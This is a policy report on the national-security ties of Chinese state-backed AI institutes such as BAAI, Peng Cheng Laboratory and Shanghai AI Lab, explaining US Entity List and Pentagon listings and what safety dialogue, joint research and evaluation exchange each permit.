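# National-security ties of Chinese state AI institutes and their credibility as international safety partners

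## The institutes and the work foreign partners do with them

Much of China's research on AI safety comes from state-backed institutes, meaning research bodies that central or local government founded, supervises or mainly funds, whatever their legal form. Foreign governments and universities that want to discuss dangerous AI with China therefore deal largely with these institutes. US agencies and human rights groups accuse some of them of serving the police surveillance system or the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. People disagree about whether the accused institutes can still be useful partners in making AI safer, and for which kinds of work.

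In late 2023, the UK and the US set up AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. A year later, ten founding members formed an international network of such institutes, without China. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the network's first meetings in San Francisco, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. In February 2025, eight Chinese institutions presented themselves jointly as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

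### The institutes most active in AI safety

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) dates from November 2018. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) describes how China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government jointly announced it, with backing from universities and companies. BAAI calls itself a non-profit research institute. It develops large AI models, gives many of them away, and runs FlagEval, a platform for testing models. The South China Morning Post reported more than 47 million downloads of BAAI's open-source language models.

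BAAI's main contribution to safety is probably as a host, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. IAPS was looking for Chinese bodies doing the same kind of work as the US and UK AI safety institutes. BAAI's annual conferences have included safety sessions with foreign speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. BAAI is also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where mostly Chinese and Western scientists agree joint statements on extreme risks.

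Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) does more of the technical work. It is one of China's "New R&D Institutes", state-backed laboratories that compete at the frontier of AI development, a role that big technology companies fill in the US. A *Profile* of the laboratory by MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, describes its director, Zhou Bowen, who came from IBM and the online retailer JD.com, as both a proponent of artificial general intelligence and an advocate of strong guardrails around it. The laboratory exists mainly to support China's AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, but it also does substantial safety work. Its staff built OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, and SALAD-Bench, a set of questions that tests, among other things, whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI,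 a Beijing safety research and consulting group, published a strategy for reducing the risks of advanced AI, along with results from the laboratory's own risk tests, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The newsletter Import AI described one such assessment, of about 20 Chinese and Western models, and found its results similar to those of Western laboratories.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is in charge of telecoms. It has tested AI systems for outside clients since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks model outputs for gender bias, violence, offences against "public order and morality", and "appeals for rights". The last category may reflect a worry about machines escaping human control. Companies take part at least partly because a good score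 helps sell their products. According to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, CAICT opened a new round of safety assessments in 2026, for which Chinese companies can register. CAICT also leads the country's main AI industry alliance, which probably gives it considerable influence over companies.

Two policy institutes matter most at Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing. The Institute for AI International Governance, led by the public policy scholar Xue Lan, studies how countries might govern AI and runs a yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts. The Center for International Security and Strategy shares many staff with that institute and organises a long-running AI dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington. AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number and draws many of its leading staff from the university.

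The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, takes part in CnAISDA through its Institute of Automation. According to Beijing Normal University, research teams from the academy, Tsinghua and CAICT contribute to a separate Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. In 2026 that institute released a tool for auditing the security of the AI agent OpenClaw, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. The number of people involved is small, and the same few institutions take part in several of these organizations.

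### Peng Cheng Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI

Three other laboratories are relevant here mainly because of what critics say about their military or surveillance work. None was on CnAISDA's published member list at its launch.

The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018. It builds very large computing systems and lets others use them. Huawei and Baidu, for example, trained language models on its "Cloud Brain". According to MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, researchers affiliated with the laboratory wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues based in Europe between 2017 and 2022. Some of its staff have done technical safety research, and its director, Gao Wen, has warned publicly of severe AI accidents. The laboratory is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so exports of US-controlled items to it need a licence.

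Zhejiang Lab has received at least $1.25 billion from the provincial government, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). The foundation, a campaigning organisation, paid the consultancy Strategy Risks to carry out the investigation behind that figure. The investigation examined the lab's work on tracking and recognising people, and its partnerships with six PLA institutes. The lab appears to play only a small part in AI safety, as the IAPS survey profiles three state-backed research laboratories (BAAI, Peng Cheng and Shanghai AI Lab) but not Zhejiang Lab.

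Two United Nations profiles of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI) differ on who founded it. The UN Office for South-South Cooperation names Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the government of Shanghai's Minhang District, the state developer Lingang Group and the facial-recognition company SenseTime. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, names the university and the Shanghai city government, and says they founded it in 2019. In both accounts, it is a joint venture of a university and local government, and its purpose is to turn AI research into industrial products. Its director since 2020, Lu Jun, is a senior scientist from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state arms and electronics company.

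**SAIRI and Shanghai AI Lab are different bodies.** People often confuse them, and Shanghai AI Lab's various English names (SHLAB, SAIL and "the Shanghai lab") add to the confusion. SAIRI's director comes from CETC, an arms company. OpenCompass and SALAD-Bench belong to Shanghai AI Lab. Anyone who confuses the two will attribute the CETC link to the wrong laboratory or credit SAIRI with safety research that others did.

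### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian and military bodies. Under this policy, the army can buy from a laboratory, use its equipment, share its staff or take up its results without owning or commanding it. A foreign partner can therefore infer less from a Chinese laboratory's civilian status than it might hope.

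Peng Cheng is a civilian laboratory, not a unit of the PLA, but the PLA very likely uses it. Two civilian governments founded it, and its known computing customers include ordinary technology companies. It also hosts one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated computer network on which people practise attack and defence. MERICS reports a belief that the PLA rehearses offensive operations there. This is weaker evidence than a documented contract, but it fits what is known of the people involved. Fang Binxing, the engineer behind both the range and China's internet censorship system, has called for AI that makes cyberattacks more adaptable and harder to detect. MERICS also counts around 410 scientists at Peng Cheng in fields the state designates as frontier and strategic, and considers their work likely to contribute directly to military-civil fusion.

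American universities also take defence money. The Human Rights Foundation's complaint includes a 2022 project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was partly funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but this funding does not make MIT part of the US armed forces. In China, however, the state has made transferring civilian research to the military a goal, and it has more ways to press for it. A US government study, *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, found that the Party guides both academia and private industry. A Chinese laboratory that has no military contract may therefore find it hard to refuse one later.

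The phrase "military ties" alone is almost useless for judging a partner, because it can mean a contract, a joint project, shared staff, a co-authored paper or a shared parent body, and these differ greatly in significance. Lu Jun's post at SAIRI is a case of shared staff. It is good evidence of whom the institute's director knows, but weak evidence of what its researchers work on. A contract to build a weapon component would be much stronger evidence of their work.

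### Dialogue, joint research and evaluation exchange

Foreign partners do three kinds of work with these institutes, and what changes hands grows more sensitive from one to the next.

**Dialogue** is the mildest form of cooperation. It may be official, between governments, or it may be Track II, meaning talks between experts without official authority, or Track 1.5, where officials attend in a private capacity. The partners discuss which risks each side takes seriously, what wording both could sign, and whom to call in the other country in a crisis. At a dialogue alongside the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design, as AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* recounts. Such talks don't require sharing code or data, but the host gains some prestige and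 each side learns a little about what worries the other.

In **joint research**, people from both sides work on one problem and usually publish the result. They share methods, code and data, and sometimes also share computing time or host each other's students. Anyone, including the PLA, can read the published paper, but a co-author also gains skill from doing the work, including from failed attempts that papers don't mention.

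How much an institute's security ties matter depends on the subject of the joint work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors, examines how the two countries could check each other's promises about AI. Everything of value in such a paper is meant for both governments to read. The University of Bath's CAMERA 2.0 programme, by contrast, worked on gait recognition, which identifies people by the way they walk. It had $13 million of British public money and listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. By the Human Rights Foundation's count, Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI have written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. That total includes both medical imaging and crowd tracking, so it measures contact better than harm.

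**Evaluation exchange** is the sharing of methods, tools, results or model access so that two sides can test AI systems for dangerous abilities or failures. A general description of a method is often harmless, but the tools may be hazardous. For example, testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires expert questions and correct answers, which are themselves hazardous. Results can reveal how to bypass a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed them. Access to an unreleased model, or to one with its safeguards switched off, reveals even more.

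Even inside China, an outside test of an AI model needs careful terms. When DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of one of its models, Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). A cross-border exchange would have to settle the same terms and also decide what each government may see.

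The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina points out. Chinese policy thinking about AI *anquan* is older than the current international discussion of AI safety. A CAICT score for *anquan* may cover political and moral acceptability as well as physical danger, and a foreign institute that received only the total could not tell which of these it reflected.

Anyone can test a publicly released model and publish the results without an exchange. An exchange is worth its risks only if it provides unpublished tests, information about unpublished failures, or deeper access to models than the public has.

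### What makes a partner credible

An institute's credibility involves three separate questions: whether it can keep shared material from the military (security), whether it can speak and act for itself (independence), and whether it reaches the people who make decisions (influence). Foreign discussion tends to conflate them, and a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to another.

Peng Cheng's director warns about severe AI accidents and runs a major state laboratory, which is a reasonable sign of influence. But the laboratory does badly on security because of its cyber range. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the full text of the IAPS survey, considered both facts and concluded that the laboratory's close military links made it less suitable for international engagement.

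Institutes with more influence also tend to have less independence. CAICT reaches decision-makers because it is inside a ministry, which also makes it hard for a foreign partner to tell CAICT's view from the ministry's. A similar doubt applies to Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. In a July 2026 interview, he compared AI development to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs a safe foothold. He also praised the steadiness of China's leadership on the subject and contrasted it with the swings between America's two parties (范 and 江, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*). He may well believe both things, but a listener abroad has no good way of knowing whether he could have said the opposite.

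The most important question about a partner depends on the work. In a dialogue it is influence, since little secret information is shared and the hope is that the message reaches the leadership. In an evaluation exchange it is security, and a partner with excellent connections to the leadership may be the wrong one to trust with an unpublished test. Joint research falls between the two, depending on its subject. By this reasoning, Peng Cheng's cyber range is a weak reason to exclude Gao Wen from a conference but a strong reason not to share new tests of cyberattack skills with his laboratory.

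## US government lists and what they forbid

Under US export law, Americans may generally talk to a Chinese institute on the Entity List, but they need a licence to send it almost anything that isn't already public. Two of the institutes described above, BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, were added to the list in early 2025. Three other US lists come up in the same arguments, and people often mix them up even though their effects differ. The Treasury's list forbids nearly all dealings, while one of the Pentagon's lists mainly affects who can sell to the Pentagon.

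### How a body gets on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, publishes the list. The End-User Review Committee makes the decisions, and its members represent Commerce (the chair), State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Adding a body takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, according to the Bureau's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

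The federal export regulations, published online in eCFR's *Control Policy*, set the legal test for a listing. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a body has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The regulations give examples of conduct that can justify a listing, such as supporting terrorists, supplying weapons or obstructing American officials who want to check where exported goods ended up, but the committee may go beyond these examples. A body can also be listed through no fault of its own, for instance because its government keeps refusing to let those officials in.

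After the vote, the bureau publishes a final rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The law lets it do this without warning the body or inviting comments. The rule includes the body's name, aliases and addresses, and a reason that may be only a sentence or two long, but not the underlying evidence.

Each entry also specifies which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications. For most Chinese research bodies, the requirement covers every item "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). This includes American goods, software and technical know-how, even ordinary products that other buyers in China can get without a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. A "policy of denial" is stricter still. Some entries are milder, such as the one for SenseTime's Beijing company,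 where officials decide case by case on items needed to detect or treat infectious disease and presume denial for most other things. Exceptions that let exporters ship to other buyers without a licence almost never apply to listed bodies.

A listed body can request removal by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons. The committee's decision on the request is the agency's final decision. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so any one department can block it.

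### The BAAI listing

On 25 March 2025, the bureau added 80 entities to the list, twelve of them for work on advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips. The twelve included BAAI and six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese cloud computing company. Many of the others had nothing to do with AI, including suspected suppliers to Iran's drone programme and companies connected with a South African flying school that the US accuses of training Chinese military pilots.

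The Bureau of Industry and Security published the official reason three days later in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). It jointly accused BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items "in support of China's military modernization". It added, more specifically, that they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes.

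The bureau left out most of what a potential partner would want to know, including the specific models and chips, any military customers or contracts, the dates, which American items BAAI had sought, and whether it had obtained them. Because one sentence covers both BAAI and the company, it's unclear whether BAAI worked on both models and chips. BAAI is known for models, so the chips may have been the company's work. The notice lists both at addresses on the same floor of the same Beijing building, which suggests they are connected but doesn't show how.

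The bureau described the twelve AI and computing entities slightly differently in its press release, saying they were developing technology for Chinese users "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". This is a weaker charge than developing models for defence purposes, because a company with ties to the arms industry might want a language model for non-military work such as accounting. The notice has more legal weight, but the difference matters to anyone trying to work out what BAAI did.

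BAAI's entry requires a licence for all items subject to the regulations, and applications face a presumption of denial. Applications for the Inspur subsidiaries face a stricter policy of denial. BAAI's entry also carries "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made outside the US. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* describes the foreign direct product rule that underlies this extension, through which the US controls foreign-made products that contain important American technology. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence to be shipped to BAAI.

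BAAI objected immediately. In a statement quoted by ABC News, it said it was "shocked" that a "private non-profit scientific research institution" was on the list, called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis", and asked the US to withdraw it. Chen's South China Morning Post article, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*, uses "non-governmental" instead of "private". *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), published by the state-owned China Daily, reports that BAAI also argued that its research was public and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety. BAAI cited about 200 released models, nearly 100 datasets and more than 600 million downloads. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the US of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese enterprises.

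The word "private" is hard to reconcile with BAAI's government origins, but those origins don't prove the military accusation, because plenty of state-backed research is civilian. BAAI's openness is a better defense against the accusation. If it publishes its models, the PLA can use them as anyone else can, without any special relationship. But published work can't show whether BAAI also did unpublished work for the military, and neither the bureau nor BAAI released documents that would.

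### The Peng Cheng listing

The Biden administration added Peng Cheng Laboratory to the Entity List on 6 January 2025. The rule has a docket number from December 2024, but it was published and took effect in January. The Trump administration added BAAI eleven weeks after Peng Cheng, so administrations of both parties have listed state-backed laboratories.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) gives the same reason for listing Peng Cheng and six other bodies, several of them optics institutes or companies. It accuses all seven of seeking American items for China's military modernisation. It also says they have "demonstrable ties" to worrying activities, including developing hypersonic weapons, using software to model weapons damage, and supporting military-civil fusion, but it doesn't say which of the seven did which. The notice doesn't establish that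 anyone used Peng Cheng's large computers to model hypersonic flight, though they could be useful for that. It also doesn't mention the laboratory's cyber range.

In the same notice, the bureau was much more precise about Chengdu RML Technology, writing that it had supplied the PLA with precision-guided missiles and satellite communication systems. The vagueness about Peng Cheng might mean that the evidence was secret or that it was weaker, and an outsider can't tell which.

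Peng Cheng's entry also covers all items subject to the regulations, with a presumption of denial. But it had no footnote 4 designation in the January notice, so the entry's controls on foreign-made goods were narrower than those in BAAI's when the two listings took effect.

### The other three lists

The US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) is the harshest of the four because it blocks payments and services as well as goods. An American who may legally pay a conference fee to a body on the Entity List usually may not pay one to a body on the SDN list.

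The Pentagon issues two lists of its own. The Section 1260H list names companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies. In June 2026 it grew from 134 entities to 188, with Alibaba and Baidu among the additions (Shi, 2026, *How will the Pentagon’s expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect*). The Section 1286 list names 130 foreign research institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and security risks.

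| List | Who issues it | What it forbids | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Sending the body US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence | Anyone, in any country, who handles such items |
| SDN list | Treasury Department | Almost all dealings, including payments and services | US persons |
| Section 1260H list | Defense Department | Pentagon contracts with the listed companies | The Pentagon and companies that want to sell to it |
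| Section 1286 list | Defense Department | Pentagon funding for fundamental research that involves a listed institution | Universities and others that take Pentagon research money |

The Section 1286 list has recently become much more important for universities. Since fiscal year 2026 began, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves a listed institution. According to Kharon, the ban also covers equipment from listed institutions and applies to all employees of the university that receives the money. The Pentagon has warned researchers that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may hurt their eligibility for federal funding. A laboratory can therefore lose its grant over a joint paper that is legal under export law.

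### Where each institute stands

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a more complicated case than BAAI or Peng Cheng, because the bureau lists its institutes one by one. On 13 July 2026 the eCFR's version of the Entity List had nine entries under the academy's name. They included the Institute of Computing Technology, listed in December 2022 with the same footnote 4 as BAAI, and institutes for physics, microelectronics and quantum research. None of the nine was for the Institute of Automation, through which the academy takes part in CnAISDA. A listing of one institute doesn't automatically cover the others, so an American who sends software to the academy has to know which institute will receive it.

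Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT, Tsinghua University, Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI do not appear in the two notices that listed BAAI and Peng Cheng. The bureau can add an organization at any time without warning, so checking those notices does not replace searching the current list by name, alias and address on the day of a transfer.

SAIRI's founders include SenseTime and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, if the UN Office for South-South Cooperation is right. SenseTime's Beijing company has been on the Entity List since October 2019, and the Pentagon added Shanghai Jiao Tong to the Section 1286 list in 2026, along with Fudan and Shandong universities. SAIRI doesn't inherit either listing, but an American scientist with Pentagon funding would have to ask whether a colleague at SAIRI also holds a post at Shanghai Jiao Tong.

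Most of these institutes aren't companies, so the Section 1260H list is a poor guide to them. It is more informative about companies connected to them, such as Baidu, which uses Peng Cheng's computers.

Some exports to a body can be restricted even if it is on no list. The regulations restrict certain items for any military user or military use in China. The bureau can also tell an exporter privately that shipments to a particular body need a licence. The public Entity List therefore does not include every body the government suspects.

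### Companies that a listed body owns

In September 2025, the bureau issued a rule that automatically extended listings to foreign entities owned at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed bodies. It suspended the rule that November for one year as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the continuing trade truce.

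As of early December 2026, a company majority-owned by BAAI is not subject to BAAI's licence requirement merely because of that ownership. The bureau can still list the company by name, or require a licence if it thinks the company is acting as a front for BAAI. If the ownership rule comes back into force, exporters will have to find out who owns their Chinese partners. For SAIRI, they would have to work out whether listed bodies together hold half of it. Its director's career at CETC wouldn't count, although many of CETC's research institutes are on the list, because the rule concerns ownership, not staff.

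### What export law leaves free

The export regulations don't cover published information, except for some encryption software. Information counts as published if anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on, as with a paper on a public website, code in an open repository or a talk at a public conference. An AI model that anyone can download is generally free to share for the same reason. The exclusion also covers drafts that researchers send to co-authors, including foreign ones, if they intend to publish the work.

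The export rules have a separate exclusion for fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The exclusion covers knowledge and software that result from this research and that the researchers intend to publish. It doesn't cover everything used in the research. For example, it doesn't allow a company to send its confidential software to Beijing because an open university project needs it, and a graphics card needs a licence even if it will be used for academic work.

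US rules also let Americans release certain less sensitive technology and software to listed bodies to develop a standard that will be published. Engineers from these bodies often sit on the same international committees as Americans, and MERICS notes that Peng Cheng's scientists take part in standardisation. The exemption could help people agree on a common format for reporting AI test results, but it would be a poor basis for sharing secret test questions about biological weapons.

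Separate rules limit all these freedoms by forbidding Americans to support certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, even when the support involves no controlled item. Harmless material would not excuse a researcher who knew that a seminar was really for a Chinese military intelligence unit.

### Four things an American might do with BAAI

Suppose that an American university researcher, an expert in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, wants to work with BAAI.

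**She attends a workshop.** BAAI invites her to a public workshop in Beijing, where she presents a published paper, answers questions and pays the registration fee. BAAI's Entity List entry forbids none of this, because she sends BAAI no controlled item. That could change if she met privately with BAAI's engineers afterwards and explained an unpublished technique in detail, since sharing technical know-how can be an export even if it is only spoken. An SDN designation would be far more restrictive and could bar her from paying the fee.

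**She then co-writes an open paper** with two BAAI scientists on how to measure whether models conceal their abilities. They intend to publish everything and have accepted no secrecy conditions, so she may send them drafts and discuss the results with them. If a sponsor insisted on approving the paper before publication, she could lose the protection of the fundamental research exclusion. If her laboratory has Pentagon money and a third co-author comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, she has a funding problem under Section 1286, though the export rules still allow the paper.

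**She sends an unpublished testing tool.** The tool runs hundreds of conversations with a model and scores the answers. She doesn't plan to publish it, because its questions could help people find weaknesses in models. She needs a licence to send it to BAAI, and officials will presume that the answer is no. This applies even though the tool is for safety and she could send it to most Chinese universities without a licence. She could post it on a public website for BAAI to download, but criminals and the PLA could then download it too.

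This is awkward for AI safety because the more dangerous a test would be in the wrong hands, the stronger the reason to share it privately with a few trusted people, and the listing restricts private sharing. The restriction applies mainly to what she sends to BAAI. Receiving one of BAAI's own tools isn't an export, though she should be careful about sending back detailed technical improvements.

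**She shares model weights or chips.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Sending them to BAAI requires a licence unless they are already public. In January 2025 the US created a special export category for the weights of certain advanced models, but the bureau abolished it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). She still needs a licence for unpublished weights, because BAAI's entry applies to all items subject to the regulations, whatever their category.

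She could instead keep the model on her own computer and let BAAI send it questions over the internet. The weights would never leave her laboratory, and Commerce has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. This might be the easiest lawful form of evaluation exchange with a listed institute, but it carries legal risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule contains contestable assertions about whether Chinese companies' earlier remote access to American chips in data centres was legal. A careful university would ask the bureau before opening an unreleased model to BAAI.

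Sending BAAI an advanced AI chip requires a licence, which the US is very unlikely to grant. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. But the conditions in the Federal Register keep the separate bans on particular users in place. They also require the Chinese buyer to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely, so BAAI can't get around its listing by renting time from a company that bought them lawfully.

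The November 2026 rule tightened controls on remote access outside China too. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A small evaluation project would need far less. The rule is aimed at companies that train large models abroad, and a researcher who lends a colleague a few hours of computing is not its obvious target.

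Entity List restrictions apply to American items anywhere in the world, so a British researcher would need a US licence to send a listed institute an American company's unpublished software. A testing tool she had written in Britain without controlled American components might fall outside the US rules, although British export law could still apply.

### What a listing proves

Government departments decide by vote which organisations go on the Entity List, based on evidence that is at least partly secret. The legal test for listing is much easier to meet than the one in a criminal trial, and BAAI and Peng Cheng had no right to a hearing before they were listed. No court has found that either institute worked for the PLA.

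The judgement still deserves some weight because the committee includes the Defense Department and can draw on intelligence that outside researchers never see. The law allowed the bureau to list BAAI by alleging only a risk of future military work, but the bureau stated as fact that BAAI and the company listed with it had already developed technology for defence purposes. This makes some kind of defence link more likely, though it doesn't show whether the link was a contract, a joint project or something looser. A partner deciding whether to share a sensitive test should take the listing seriously, but it is much less useful for judging whether BAAI's scientists mean what they say about AI risk.

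Politics also affects the lists. The US suspended the rule on majority-owned companies for a trade deal, even though the ownership links that worried officials in September 2025 still existed in November. Nazak Nikakhtar, a lawyer and former senior Commerce official, told Kharon that governments tend to use such powers first where their actions are easy to defend in court, and then more widely. If she is right, an institute's absence from a list may mean only that officials have not considered it yet.

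A listing also doesn't forbid conversation. As far as the Entity List is concerned, Gao Wen may still speak at an American conference.

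## What contracts, papers and personnel records show about defence links

Chinese military buyers publish some of their contracts. Researchers in the US and Europe search these, along with the affiliations listed on scientific papers and the directors' biographies on institutes' websites, for defence links that governments allege but rarely document. The firmest findings concern Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which both won military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. *AI Safety in China #19* describes both as founding members of CnAISDA. The studies identify no military AI contracts for Shanghai AI Lab, or for BAAI, which the US accuses of developing AI models for defence purposes.

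### Contracts with the PLA

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is probably the largest public study of who sells AI to the PLA. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The buyer was usually the PLA itself and sometimes a state arms company.

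The researchers searched military procurement notices for a long list of Chinese AI terms. They sorted the results by the words in each project's title and again with an OpenAI language model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods gave different results. Each notice gives the winner and the project title, and about three-quarters also give the price. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more. Where a winner named a parent organisation on its website, they credited the contract to the parent.

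"AI-related" here covers language models and targeting software, but also drones, virtual reality and data-processing systems. Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million, very little compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

Organisations with old military ties won the most contracts. CETC, the state arms and electronics company, won 90. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, worth at least $19.8 million.

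Five of the academy's contracts went to its Institute of Automation. One was for audio-processing algorithms, and another was for a study of how AI could detect magnetic anomalies, which navies look for to find submarines. McFaul and colleagues think the study will probably help develop advanced sensors, but they don't establish that finding submarines was its purpose. The institute also holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms.

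The institute was already doing this mixture of work by 2021. *Eyes Wide Open* (Stoff and Tiffert, 2021), a case study for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found that the institute's subdivisions and commercial affiliates contributed to fields such as medicine while also working with China's public security organs. A foreign scientist could therefore have an entirely benign project with one team at the institute while another team works for the police or the navy.

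Tsinghua won seven contracts, including one for a prototype that models the behaviour of several cooperating AI agents and one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. The university also has cooperation agreements with two state companies that make missiles and spacecraft. But the study credits the contracts to the university as a whole. It doesn't connect them with the Institute for AI International Governance or the Center for International Security and Strategy, the two Tsinghua bodies that foreign AI experts usually meet, and policy institutes like these are unlikely to have supplied the drone software.

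Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of SAIRI's founders, won 15 contracts, including one for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. CSET credited contracts to parent organisations, so the 15 could in principle include one that SAIRI won, though nothing in the study suggests that they do.

The PLA also buys work that looks much like AI safety research. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for tools to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think the tools will probably help assess how robust certain systems are. An army that relies on AI needs to know when its systems will fail, and can use many of the same tests as a civilian safety institute, so the PLA would plausibly find safety research useful. The contracts don't show that it has taken any such research from the institutes discussed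 here.

### Institutes missing from the contract data

McFaul and colleagues don't mention BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, Peng Cheng, Zhejiang Lab, SAIRI or CAICT in their discussion of the leading suppliers. Only 55 research institutions won two or more contracts, and 51 of them are universities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is presumably one of the other four, so it is unlikely that more than a few of the state laboratories were regular suppliers through open procurement in those two years.

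They could still have won one contract each, because the study doesn't list the more than 1,200 organisations that won only once. It also leaves out classified contracts, lacks some notices from early 2023 and stops at the end of 2024, before the US listed either BAAI or Peng Cheng. A state laboratory might also do military research under a government grant, which wouldn't produce a procurement notice.

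The search terms leave another small gap. They include PanGu, a family of Huawei models, but not the names of BAAI's or Shanghai AI Lab's models, so the search could have missed a notice that used only a model's brand name. This probably matters little, because the search would have caught a notice that mentioned a "large model" or "language model".

A good reputation doesn't rule out defence links either. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their defence ties, considered East China Normal University "low risk", but it won five contracts in CSET's data, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

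### Zhejiang Lab, SAIRI and CETC

The case against Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI relies on partnerships, staff and papers. Most of it comes from "Shared Labs, Shared Harm" (December 2025), an investigation the Human Rights Foundation paid Strategy Risks to do. Strategy Risks sells intelligence on China-related risks to companies, non-profits and investors, so it benefits when potential clients worry about those risks. This is a reason to check its interpretations, but not to dismiss the papers it cites, which anyone can look up.

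The two laboratories published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), so the roughly 3,000 with overseas co-authors make up a little over a quarter of their output. NTD, a sister outlet of The Epoch Times, is strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, but its article gives more detail about the investigation than the foundation's own announcement.

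SAIRI's director, Lu Jun, has ties to CETC, and Zhejiang Lab has a partnership with the company. CETC makes military radars, drones and command systems. It also built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system that the authorities used in the mass detentions in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live.

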